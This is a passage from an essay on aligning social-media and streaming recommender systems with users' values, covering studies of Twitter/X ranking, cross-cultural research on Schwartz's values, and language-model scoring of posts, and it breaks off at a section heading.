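Sanders replied under the post that he didn't know what it would mean for Netflix to be misaligned. He was certain that people preferred its recommendations to random ones but saw no way to measure how far they fell short of ideal. If recommendations based on stated preferences made more people cancel, he asked, would that mean their true preference was not to have Netflix? He added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than hours watched, so it has a reason to offer what people think is worth paying for. The subscription argument is much weaker for X or Facebook, where most users pay nothing and advertisers pay for their attention.

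The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that there was a problem to solve. Vendrov and Nixon had linked recommenders to damaged relationships and political radicalisation, and Shah thought the evidence was thin. Vendrov agreed, and the post has included a correction since October 2021.

Shah's other worry was whether any given change would help or harm. Vendrov answered that some changes, such as optimising for people's considered judgement in retrospect, would probably do good even if recommenders were causing no particular harm. Shah responded with ways such changes could go wrong. A platform might collect thousands of considered judgements and train a model to predict more of them, but if the people who gave the judgements were unusually earnest, the feed might steer everybody away from "mindless fun". If people sincerely asked for less "unvirtuous fun", they might find the result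 dull and leave. And if users could instruct a feed in plain language, they might use it to look for evidence that their opponents were terrible.

Shah's cases are invented, but they show a weakness in extrapolated volition. Nobody can observe what a person would want if he had more time, so a designer has to estimate it, and her own tastes can easily influence the estimate. Vendrov and Nixon themselves warned that a system built to reduce anger might suppress anger that people are right to feel, such as anger about a genocide.

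### How clicks can mislead

Even somebody who cares only about users' own preferences has a reason to distrust engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) mathematically models people who do things in the moment that they don't want on reflection. The platform in the model wants to make its users better off, but it observes only their engagement. Some changes to the content that raise engagement also improve users' welfare, but others make users less happy. In one case engagement climbs steadily until users suddenly quit. Netflix would notice the cancellations, but perhaps only after months of making its service worse.

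A defender of revealed preferences could answer that users can retrain a feed by clicking on better things. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) works out how hard that is. One of its examples is a listener who wants calm music while he works, on a service that keeps playing similar songs until he stops it. Suppose that once loud music is on he tends to leave it on, and stops after any given song with probability 0.1, compared with 0.25 for calm music. These numbers are invented, but they mean that a loud start brings the platform about 1/0.1 = 10 songs of listening, and a calm start about 1/0.25 = 4. If he always accepts a calm suggestion and accepts a loud one with probability f, the platform gains more from suggesting calm music only when

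10f < 4

so he has to refuse more than 60% of the loud suggestions. It is harder still if other users with different tastes have shaped what the algorithm suggests by default. A listener who gives in half the time will keep getting loud music, although he has refused it often enough for a friend to take the hint.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal ones. They first asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles,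 and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Some received the article ranked highest by the actual-preference model, some the one ranked highest by the ideal-preference model, and some a random one.

The two models agreed for many people. The table covers the 2,504 participants in the comparison for whom they disagreed. Every row except the first uses a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
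|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Thought their time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The first model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the second was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance. People clicked on the scandal more and enjoyed it more, but thought the tips did them more good. Both kinds of recommendation beat the random article on every measure, so Sanders was right about that comparison. But the experiment also offers a way to measure something more demanding, and it weakens the charge of paternalism because the second model predicted each person's own ideals.

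Most of these results are stated preferences too, since nobody had to pay for the service or come back the next day. The phrase "better off" may also invite flattering answers, but the same participants readily admitted that they enjoyed the less worthy articles more, so they weren't only trying to look good. The last row is weaker evidence because the difference is small, and a single article can't show whether people would stay with a feed full of financial advice.

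### What Twitter's ranking added

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The second set served as a baseline, because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets however the platform ranks them. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

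The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47), and the gap was wider among political tweets (0.75). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 each), and left readers with a slightly worse opinion of that side (0.17).

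Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), so engagement has some use as a guide. They reported feeling angrier after reading the algorithm's tweets, but also slightly happier. When the tweets were political, though, they preferred the chronological ones (0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, which would normally be taken as a revealed preference for it. On politics, at least, Twitter seems to have held people's attention partly with tweets they would rather not have seen.

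Milli and colleagues then built a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, and it made readers happier.

Nearly all the fall in partisanship, however, came from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. They saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much as before towards the other side. This makes Shah's imagined users, who look for proof that their opponents are terrible, seem more plausible.

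A small change to how ties were broken largely fixed this. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had ordered them at random. When they put the less hostile tweets first instead, hostility fell sharply without shutting out the other side. The researchers, not the users, chose to favor less hostility, but this only affected the order of tweets that a user had rated equally. It is a very mild form of paternalism, and it suggests that a platform could use a widely shared value to break ties without overruling anybody's stated wishes.

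The third feed had only about twenty tweets to draw on, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets might find polite ones from the other side that people would like to see. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Users' values and X's ranking

Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets, whereas Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. They compared how participants ranked Schwartz's nineteen values with the values a language model labelled in each person's feeds.

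A browser extension collected the Following feed, which contains posts from accounts the person follows, and the For You feed, which X's algorithm selects. For each value, the researchers estimated its amplification, which is how much expressing the value changed the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the For You feed. The comparison excluded posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, which also make up much of the For You feed.

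To compare two rankings they used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the gap between a value's places in the two rankings. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a woman ranks caring first, then independent thought, tradition and wealth, while the algorithm promotes tradition most, then independent thought, wealth and caring. In her order, the gaps are 3, 0, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4.

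People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. Democrats and Republicans do this equally. But the average correlation with what X amplified was −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.13). The table compares the parties.

| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
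|---|---|---|
| What X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What X amplified, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| What users thought X amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

These correlations are fairly weak. X's ranking was mildly at odds with Democrats' values and nearly unrelated to Republicans', so it was far from inverting either group's values. The second study replicated the difference between the parties but not the negative result for Republicans.

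X's algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts expressing conformity to rules, societal security and tradition. It demoted posts expressing caring and dependability, but also those expressing self-enhancement, the group of values that includes wealth and power, so it wasn't simply rewarding people's least admirable motives.

### Replies

People follow accounts that share their values, but X's algorithm picks out posts that don't. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. The algorithm then counts the reply as interest and shows them more posts like it, which leads to more arguing.

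Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded, but X weighted them heavily. Every 100 such actions would include about 7 replies, worth 92 points under the 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. If the other 93 were all likes, they would be worth 47 points, so replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total. This rough estimate assumes that X's predictions are right on average and ignores every other action. It may understate the importance of replies, since Social Media Today lists a separate weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. With the reply weight of 5.0 that X published in August 2026, the same calculation gives replies about two-fifths of the total.

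The explanation is plausible but unproven, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test it by changing the weight on replies. Their data on individual behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the table's row for replies depends on about 65 replies. They measured the values in the posts people replied to, not the tone of the replies, so the hostility is an inference from other research.

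The gap between the parties may have a simpler cause. Epstein and colleagues seem to compare everybody with the same pattern of amplification, estimated across the whole sample. If so, X's amplification of tradition and security would suit Republicans better even if nobody argued. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that there might just be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

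Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the theory in his response to the study. He said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. According to Bier, X gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts in July 2026, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to X's published code, describes the change as adding 15 to the ordinary weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. Bier's account of the effect is an insider's summary, not a published experiment, but it suggests that the 2024 data come from a feed that X has since changed.

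The likes and reposts in the table support revealed preferences more than the headline result does. When people follow an account, or like or repost a post, their behaviour agrees reasonably well with the values they state. Some of the agreement on reposts may reflect how people want to be seen, since a repost goes out under their own name. Still, the conflict is less between what people say they value and what they do than between replies and nearly everything else they do. A platform that wanted to respect users' choices could give more weight to the deliberate ones.

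But then someone has to decide which choices are deliberate. A designer who weights a reply at 27 times a like is judging what people want, just as much as one who adds a term for caring. This considerably weakens the anti-paternalist argument, because no platform can follow behaviour without deciding which behaviour counts. The argument is still a good reason to make that decision in public and to let users change it.

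Feeds also should not necessarily match people's stated values as closely as possible, since that could create the value-based filter bubble that Kolluri and colleagues worry about. Michael Bernstein, one of Epstein's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that feeds should neither favour confrontation nor show people only what they agree with. That is sensible, but a platform cannot determine the right balance from either clicks or a values questionnaire.

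### Other platforms and other countries

Both audits studied Americans on one platform, Twitter, and some results from Facebook differ. Milli and colleagues cite work by Amanda Agan and others, who found that ranking by engagement on Facebook showed people more posts from their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. On Twitter, ranking by stated preference showed people more posts from their own political party. This may be because people are embarrassed to favour their own race but not their own party. Switching to stated preferences could therefore reduce racial or religious division while deepening political division.

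It is also unclear whether the effects last. In an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2023, changing how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts did not significantly change how people felt about their political opponents over periods of up to three months. But the participants were still reading posts by people who had learned to write for the usual algorithm, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

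The theory about replies won't apply to every recommender. Netflix has no replies, and the midnight viewer's problem is with what he watches. On Netflix, the conflict between impulse and reflection would have to show up in viewing time, as it shows up in listening time for the person who can't turn off loud music.

Companies may have less to lose from listening to users than Sanders feared. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post, and that ranking partly by these predictions can help platforms keep users. When another experiment on Twitter demoted posts hostile to the other political side, people liked and shared posts as much as before.

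Outside the United States, people may fake their behaviour rather than their survey answers. In a country where the police can visit someone for liking a joke about the president, an anonymous survey may reflect people's values more accurately than a year of likes. The correlations could also change, even if the algorithm stayed the same. X promoted tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, which conflicted with the values of American Democrats. In a country where most users put those values first, the same ranking would look well aligned.

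## How far values are shared across cultures

A global platform that promoted tradition in its feed would please users in some countries and annoy users in others. Psychologists and anthropologists have good evidence that people in most societies recognise many of the same values, but weaker evidence that they rank these values alike. People also agree much less when they have to judge a particular post.

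### Recognising the same values

To test whether values are universal, Schwartz looked at which ones people rate alike. For *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), 9,140 teachers and students in 20 countries rated 56 items, such as wealth, obedience and social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from 7 (supreme importance) down to −1 (opposed to the person's values). A computer program turned each sample's ratings into a map. If people who cared about wealth also tended to care about social power, the two items ended up close together. Schwartz checked whether he could draw a boundary around the items for each of his ten values, and whether the regions followed the order of his circle.

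*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) extended the test to 97 samples from 44 countries. All ten values had separate regions in only 29% of the samples, but in 84% every value had its own region or shared one with a neighbour, which fits Schwartz's idea that neighbouring values overlap. The opposition between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. The results fit the theory somewhat better in Western countries than in the Far East and South America. Teachers and university students made up 83 of the samples, so the results may not hold for people with little schooling.

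Schwartz also tested spirituality as a possible eleventh value but rejected it because its items formed a region in only 42% of the samples. People in the other samples may care just as much about a spiritual life, but they don't group it with inner harmony and meaning in life in the same way.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the nineteen refined values on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. Participants read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be wealthy, and rated how similar each person was to them. The nineteen values appeared in exactly the predicted order on the combined map for all groups. All 49 groups matched that map closely on one of its two dimensions, and 40 did on the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on the second. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu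 and colleagues (2025) measured all nineteen values consistently in a sample of 9,590 people.

Some values were harder to measure than others. People's answers to the three statements about humility were consistent enough to count as one measure in only 4 of the 49 groups. Americans also disagreed about humility when Epstein and colleagues showed them a post about invisible disabilities, though they all saw concern for others in it. In about half of the 49 groups, people didn't clearly distinguish achievement, wealth and dominance. This was more common in poorer countries, perhaps because people who are struggling to get by have less reason to separate one kind of self-interest from another. A feed with separate sliders for these three values might therefore be less meaningful to a user in Accra than to one in Zurich.

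Participants in values surveys can only rate the items that researchers give them. Ethnographies, which anthropologists write after living with a group, are a useful check because most of the people they describe had never seen a values questionnaire. Curry and colleagues searched ethnographies of 60 societies for passages that praised or condemned their seven kinds of cooperation. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of his victims.

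*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search for shared values to 256 societies by using a computer to count words such as "clan", "gallant" and "ownership".

| Behaviour | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, by word count | 196 more, by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 76% |
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
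| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Bravery (with generosity, in the word counts) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Dividing disputed things fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |

The word counts are much less reliable than the human readings. In the passages that people had already read, the program found 110 of the 138 about helping family, but also flagged 469 that weren't. A word like "clan" also doesn't show whether anyone approves of helping their clan. Alfano and colleagues accept that the program overcounts, but argue that it probably does so to the same degree everywhere. If so, the 196 new societies resemble the original 60.

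The 961 favourable judgements are also less conclusive than they seem, because readers counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made disapproval harder to find. They found fairness in only nine societies, possibly because they defined it narrowly and ethnographers hadn't set out to record it.

Alfano and colleagues also found apparent counterexamples. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung San of southern Africa saw no value in fighting, and their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues think one kind of cooperation outweighs another in such cases, as when people admire a thief's courage more than they mind the theft. This explanation is plausible for the cattle theft but fits the !Kung less easily, and a theory that can explain away every exception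 is hard to test. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the earlier study, wasn't sure what would prove the theory false.

Even so, neither search found a society that thought it bad to help one's family. This strongly supports calling helping family a recognised value, especially since the ethnographies and the questionnaires have different weaknesses.

### Ranking them alike

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how people in 63 nations rank the ten original values. They used roughly representative samples from 13 nations, samples of teachers from 56 and samples of students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked highest on average, followed closely by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked lowest. The typical nation's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the others. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that no group can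 last long unless its members help each other, so parents everywhere have reason to teach benevolence early.

The newer survey of 49 groups had similar results. Each score in the table is the distance above or below a person's own average rating, on a six-point scale.

| Value | Middle group | Range of the middle half of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Independent action | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
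| Equality and justice | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Security of society | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
| Pleasure | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| Obeying rules | −0.26 | −0.46 to −0.12 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.94 to −0.33 |
| Dominance | −1.40 | −1.56 to −1.11 |

Tradition has the widest range of the nineteen values. Its low position may partly reflect the respondents' youth. The average age in many of the samples was below 25, and Schwartz and Bardi found that students care less about tradition than their teachers do.

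A correlation of 0.9 also leaves more room for disagreement than one might think. In the teachers' average ranking, self-direction is second and conformity is fifth. Suppose another country has the same ranking except that these two have changed places. Each has moved three places, so the squared gaps add up to 18, and the rank correlation used earlier to compare users with X's algorithm gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (10 × 99) = 0.89

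The two countries look nearly identical by this measure, even though most people in one might support the daughter who wants to marry outside her family's faith and most people in the other might support her family.

Some countries differ in roughly this way. In every sample of Black Africans, people put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The ratings from some of these places were unreliable because participants didn't distinguish all ten values. But the ratings from the African samples were very similar, with average correlations above 0.9, so the difference is probably real. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people, so this is a large exception for a global platform to overlook.

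Researchers find bigger differences between countries when they ask about specific issues. The World Values Survey covers topics such as religion, authority and tolerance. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to map countries along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. *Cultural values and digital gap* describes the 2023 version of the map, which sorts countries into eight groups. People in the more traditional countries put more weight on religion, family and homeland, and more often oppose divorce and abortion.

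These differences have grown. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) tracked 40 of the survey's questions from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries had moved apart on 27 of them. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, particularly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. So far, these findings give little support to the idea that the internet will produce a single set of global values.

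The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, made people choose between values by asking whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. It collected nearly 40 million answers. Around the world, people generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences divided countries into three broad clusters. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker. The participants were volunteers, many of them young men, so they didn't represent their countries very well. Still, people who all prefer to save the young may differ a good deal in how many old people they would sacrifice to do it.

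In *Morality beyond the WEIRD*, Atari and colleagues found that populations also differ in which moral foundations are most closely tied to the others. Two people may give purity the same score even though one links it closely to loyalty and authority and the other treats it as largely separate. A feed that promoted purity might therefore suit one of them much better than the other.

These results are compatible with Schwartz and Bardi's. A nurse in Cairo and a nurse in Stockholm could both put caring first and power last and still disagree about divorce, because a ranking of ten broad goals doesn't settle most specific questions. A recommender has to rank posts about specific questions like divorce as well as posts about caring in general.

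### Why national averages are hard to compare

When people in one country give a value a higher average score, they may care about it more, or they may just understand the question differently. Statisticians test for this under the name *measurement invariance*. A simple version of the model behind the test is

answer = t + k × v

Here v is how much the person cares about the value, k is how strongly caring about it raises the answer, and t is how readily people agree with the statement regardless of how much they care.

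Suppose people in two countries care about rules equally, with v at 3 and k at 1, and respond to a statement about a man who obeys rules even when nobody is watching. In one language the statement sounds like ordinary honesty, so t is 1 and people answer 4. In the other it sounds a bit servile, so t is 0 and they answer 3. The first country's average is one point higher, although its people care no more about rules.

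Researchers check in turn whether the same statements go together in every country, whether answers to each statement depend equally strongly on the underlying value (k), and whether each statement has the same baseline score (t). If k is the same, they can compare how values relate to other things, such as whether people who care about rules tend to vote for the same kind of party in each country. To compare countries' average scores on a value, they also need t to be the same.

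Schwartz and Cieciuch's questionnaire passed the first two checks for most values but failed the third for all of them. By convention, a standard measure of model fit may fall by no more than 0.01 when researchers require t to be equal, but it fell by 0.07 to 0.12. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore warn against comparing groups' averages and say that presenting them as norms would be misleading. If a platform used these averages to set different value weights for Poland and Peru, the weights might reflect the translators' word choices rather than real differences in values.

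More values pass when the test is more lenient. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (2014) allowed the measurement parameters to vary slightly between countries, and all nineteen values passed in data from eight countries, compared with ten under the strict test. This is encouraging, but people in eight countries are much more likely to interpret a questionnaire the same way than people in 49.

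Schwartz and Cieciuch think that researchers can compare rankings even when they can't compare averages. This seems right only where the gaps between values are large. Caring and dominance are 2.2 points apart in the table above, and wording is unlikely to explain all of that. But independent thought, which isn't in the table, is only 0.08 points above equality and justice, and a slightly different translation might reverse them. A designer can be fairly confident that people in most countries care more about helping those close to them than about ordering others around, but much less confident about the order of the values in the middle.

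The World Values Survey has the same problem, since the map and the study of divergence both rely on national averages. The finding that countries' values are moving apart is a little more reliable. A question that has always sounded odd in Turkish would distort Turkey's average in every round of the survey, but it wouldn't by itself make the gap with other countries grow.

### Differences within a country

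Values vary far more within countries than between them. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites research in which values and personality traits varied 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them, so a person's country accounts for only about 6–10% of the variation. Fischer and Schwartz found the same pattern in 67 countries, and *Burnout among psychotherapists* found it among therapists in 12 European countries.

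This is hard to reconcile with the idea of culture as a set of values that a nation shares, and it weakens the case for giving each country its own value weights. A platform that wants to know how much a woman in Jakarta cares about tradition will learn much more by asking her than by looking up the average for Indonesia.

Averages can also hide disagreement within a country. If half the people rate tradition highly and the other half hardly care about it, the average falls in the middle, where almost nobody is. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) propose describing a culture by how many of its people hold each set of priorities. That would also be more useful to a platform than an average. The Americans who tried Alexandria, for example, were so split over tradition that no single default would have suited most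 of them.

National differences can still matter when a group has to make a single decision. If 55% of people in one country and 45% in another would put family authority ahead of personal choice, the two populations are very similar, but a majority vote would give them opposite rules. Some values also differ more than others between countries. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that conformity came closest to the pattern expected of a cultural value, in which people agree within countries and differ between them. Conformity is also the value on which the African samples departed from the average, and on which the daughter and her family disagree.

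### From caring to a care home

Caring is the value most likely to be shared by people everywhere, so it is a good example for tracing how a value measured by a questionnaire is applied to a recommender system's feed.

People from different countries seem to understand each other's concrete examples of a value quite well. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom described behaviour that expressed various values. Some examples depended on where the students lived, but in most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them. Other students could usually match an example to the right value, even when only students in another country had given it.

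People agree less about what caring requires than about what counts as caring. In 2015 the Pew Research Center asked whether adult children have a responsibility to help an ageing parent who needs money. In Italy 87% said yes, compared with 76% in the United States and 58% in Germany, though all three are rich countries with a good deal of shared history. The Germans who said no may love their parents just as much, but some may think that caring for the old is the state's job, which their taxes already pay for.

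Suppose a man posts that he has moved his mother, who has dementia, into a care home. He writes that the nurses are kind and that he has slept through the night for the first time in a year. Readers in most countries would probably accept that the post is about caring for family. In a town where people nurse their parents at home, many would also think he had abandoned her and that a feed shouldn't present him as an example. Elsewhere, readers might admire him for finding her proper help before he collapsed. Others might not mind the care home but object to his telling strangers about her illness.

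All of these readers could put caring first on Schwartz's questionnaire. A platform could score the post 2 out of 2 for caring and get few complaints, without knowing whether promoting it would serve caring as these readers understand it. If the platform defined caring more precisely, for instance as looking after relatives in person, everyone who prefers the care home would disagree with the definition. The same problem of breadth therefore affects even the most widely shared value on the list.

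Jialun Aaron Jiang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*. In every country, people thought the worst content was much worse than the merely bad. But countries differed significantly over which kinds of content were worst. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a single set of moderation priorities doesn't suit users everywhere.

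In a more recent survey, Yannis Theocharis, Spyros Kosmidis and colleagues (2025) asked about 13,500 people in ten countries what platforms should allow. A majority in every country wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence. The overall figure was 79%, with 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia and 63% in the United States, the lowest. Only 17% of people thought users should be free to post offensive content to criticise particular groups, ranging from 9% in Brazil to 29% in the United States.

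But people who agree on what to remove may still disagree on how to order the rest. Kolluri and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues recruited only Americans, so their studies can't show which values people in Brazil or Indonesia would promote with the same sliders. Brazilians might well set caring as high as Americans do but be unhappy with the resulting posts if the model had learned what caring looks like from Americans. A good test would let people in several countries choose the same weights and then ask them whether each post was what they wanted.

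### Why agreement doesn't make a value binding

The surveys and ethnographies provide good evidence that most of Schwartz's values are universal in the weakest sense, that people nearly everywhere recognise them, though humility is among the doubtful cases. They only partly support the stronger sense, that people across cultures rank these values similarly. Caring ranks near the top and dominance near the bottom in most of the places studied, but conformity, self-direction and tradition vary more in rank. Surveys and ethnographies cannot show that a value is binding.

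In the typical group in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, protecting nature ranks twelfth of the nineteen values, just below maintaining one's public image. A designer might accept this ranking as an accurate description of what people care about and still think that a river matters more than somebody's reputation. The fact that most people give reputation more weight isn't a reason why it deserves more, so anyone arguing against her would need to give one.

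Schwartz and Bardi think that common values are common because they help groups function. This explanation weakens the argument that when people with very different histories arrive at the same value, it is some evidence that they are all responding to something real. Schwartz and Bardi add that universalism, which includes concern for outsiders, matters less when people deal mostly with their own group, and may even threaten the group's solidarity during a conflict. If they are right, a value could be popular everywhere because it helped each group hold together against the others, which would be a poor reason for a platform to promote it to people on both sides of a war.

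Agreement matters for Gabriel's worry about imposing values on people who could reasonably reject them. Fewer people could reasonably reject a platform that promoted caring than one that promoted tradition. But some people who value caring still could, because they disagree about what it requires, as the man in the care home example and his critics disagree about what he owed his mother.

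## Recognising a value in a single post

Readers disagreed about the man who moved his mother into a care home, but most could accept that his post was about caring. With many posts, readers don't even agree on which value the post is about. This matters because a user's weight for caring has no effect until each post has a score for caring, and if the scores are wrong, the feed will be wrong too, however widely people share the value.

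### Scoring a post from 0 to 6

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to score how strongly a post reflects each of Schwartz's nineteen values. Their prompt contains a definition of each value, two posts that the researchers scored by hand, and the new post with its images and link descriptions. For each value, the model returns a whole number from 0 (not reflected at all) to 6 (strongly reflected). Most posts get 0 on any particular value, but 94.4% of the 212,663 posts in one experiment scored above 0 on at least one.

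Under the prompt's definition, a post reflects a value if it supports that value, so a post that attacks the value gets 0, just as an unrelated post does. The post by the woman who is glad she married outside her family's faith might score 0 for tradition, and so would a weather forecast. A user who set tradition to 1 couldn't push her post below the forecast. A user who set it to −1, hoping to see people challenge tradition, would only get fewer posts that support it.

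*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* avoids this problem by using two classifiers. One predicts whether a value is relevant to a post, and the other predicts whether the post supports or opposes that value. Applied to more than six million Reddit posts, this method found a very negative stance towards conformity in communities for vegans and for people who want to abolish the monarchy. On the 0–6 scale, those communities would seem uninterested in conformity rather than opposed to it.

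A platform could combine the two answers into a scale from −6 to 6. But if a user set tradition to −1 only because she wanted a rest from arguments about religion, a post attacking tradition would score −1 × −6 = 6 and go to the top of her feed. She would need one setting for how much she sees about tradition and another for which side the posts take.

The model also scores a post without any information about its author, though "We look after our own" means something different from a grandmother than from a militia. For replies, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues average the scores over the whole conversation, so a sneering reply to a kind post gets some credit for that post's kindness. Some scores are odd. In one of their published examples, a post accusing an Olympic swimmer of doping gets 2 for avoiding upsetting other people and 0 for obeying rules.

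### How far people agree

An odd score is a mistake only if there is a correct score. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues tested how far people agree on the scores. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans, dropped those that made no sense out of context, and used a model to find more examples of the rarer values. Another 1,079 Americans completed a short training, passed a test on what the values mean, and then each rated 30 posts on all nineteen values. This gave 32,370 ratings of 5,211 posts.

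For each post, the researchers compared how two raters ordered the nineteen values, using the same rank correlation as in their audit of X. They did the same for several versions of GPT-4o.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| Model tuned on average ratings | 0.294 |
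| Tuned model, personalised | 0.334 |

All these numbers are low, partly because of how agreement is measured. Suppose two people each see one faint value in a post, and one chooses caring while the other chooses dependability. They agree that the other seventeen values are absent, but their correlation is slightly negative. If neither finds any values, the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the calculation, although they agree perfectly. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare methods.

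Still, the raters did see different things. One post was about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought it showed the importance of thanking people who inspire us, and another wrote, "It is about his success." Both readings are sensible, and a scale that scores each value separately can record both. The raters seem to disagree about which part of the story matters more rather than about what caring or achievement means.

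For every value except humility, people gave higher ratings to the posts that the screening model had picked as examples than to the rest. The difference for humility was not significant (1.43 against 1.35). Schwartz and Cieciuch also struggled to measure humility across cultures, so the problem may be the concept itself.

Raters differed most on caring and humility, where a typical rater was 1.62 points from the average of the others, followed by dependability at 1.51. They differed least on personal security, at 0.41, but mainly because they hardly ever saw it and so agreed on 0. Protecting nature is a better example of agreement. The typical gap was only 0.74, even though posts picked for it averaged 3.08 and other posts 0.47.

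People in most countries rank caring at or near the top of their values, yet even Americans disagree more about which posts express it than they do for almost any other value on the list. This is partly because raters see caring in so many posts, which gives them more chances to differ. The disagreement complicates efforts to build feeds on shared values.

For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly raters held the value also predicted how likely they were to find it in a post: dominance, wealth, achievement, independent thought, independent action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read, so someone who longs to be rich is more likely to notice money. But projection doesn't explain the biggest disagreements, which were over caring, humility and dependability, because none of these is among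 the eight.

### Close to the average but not to each person

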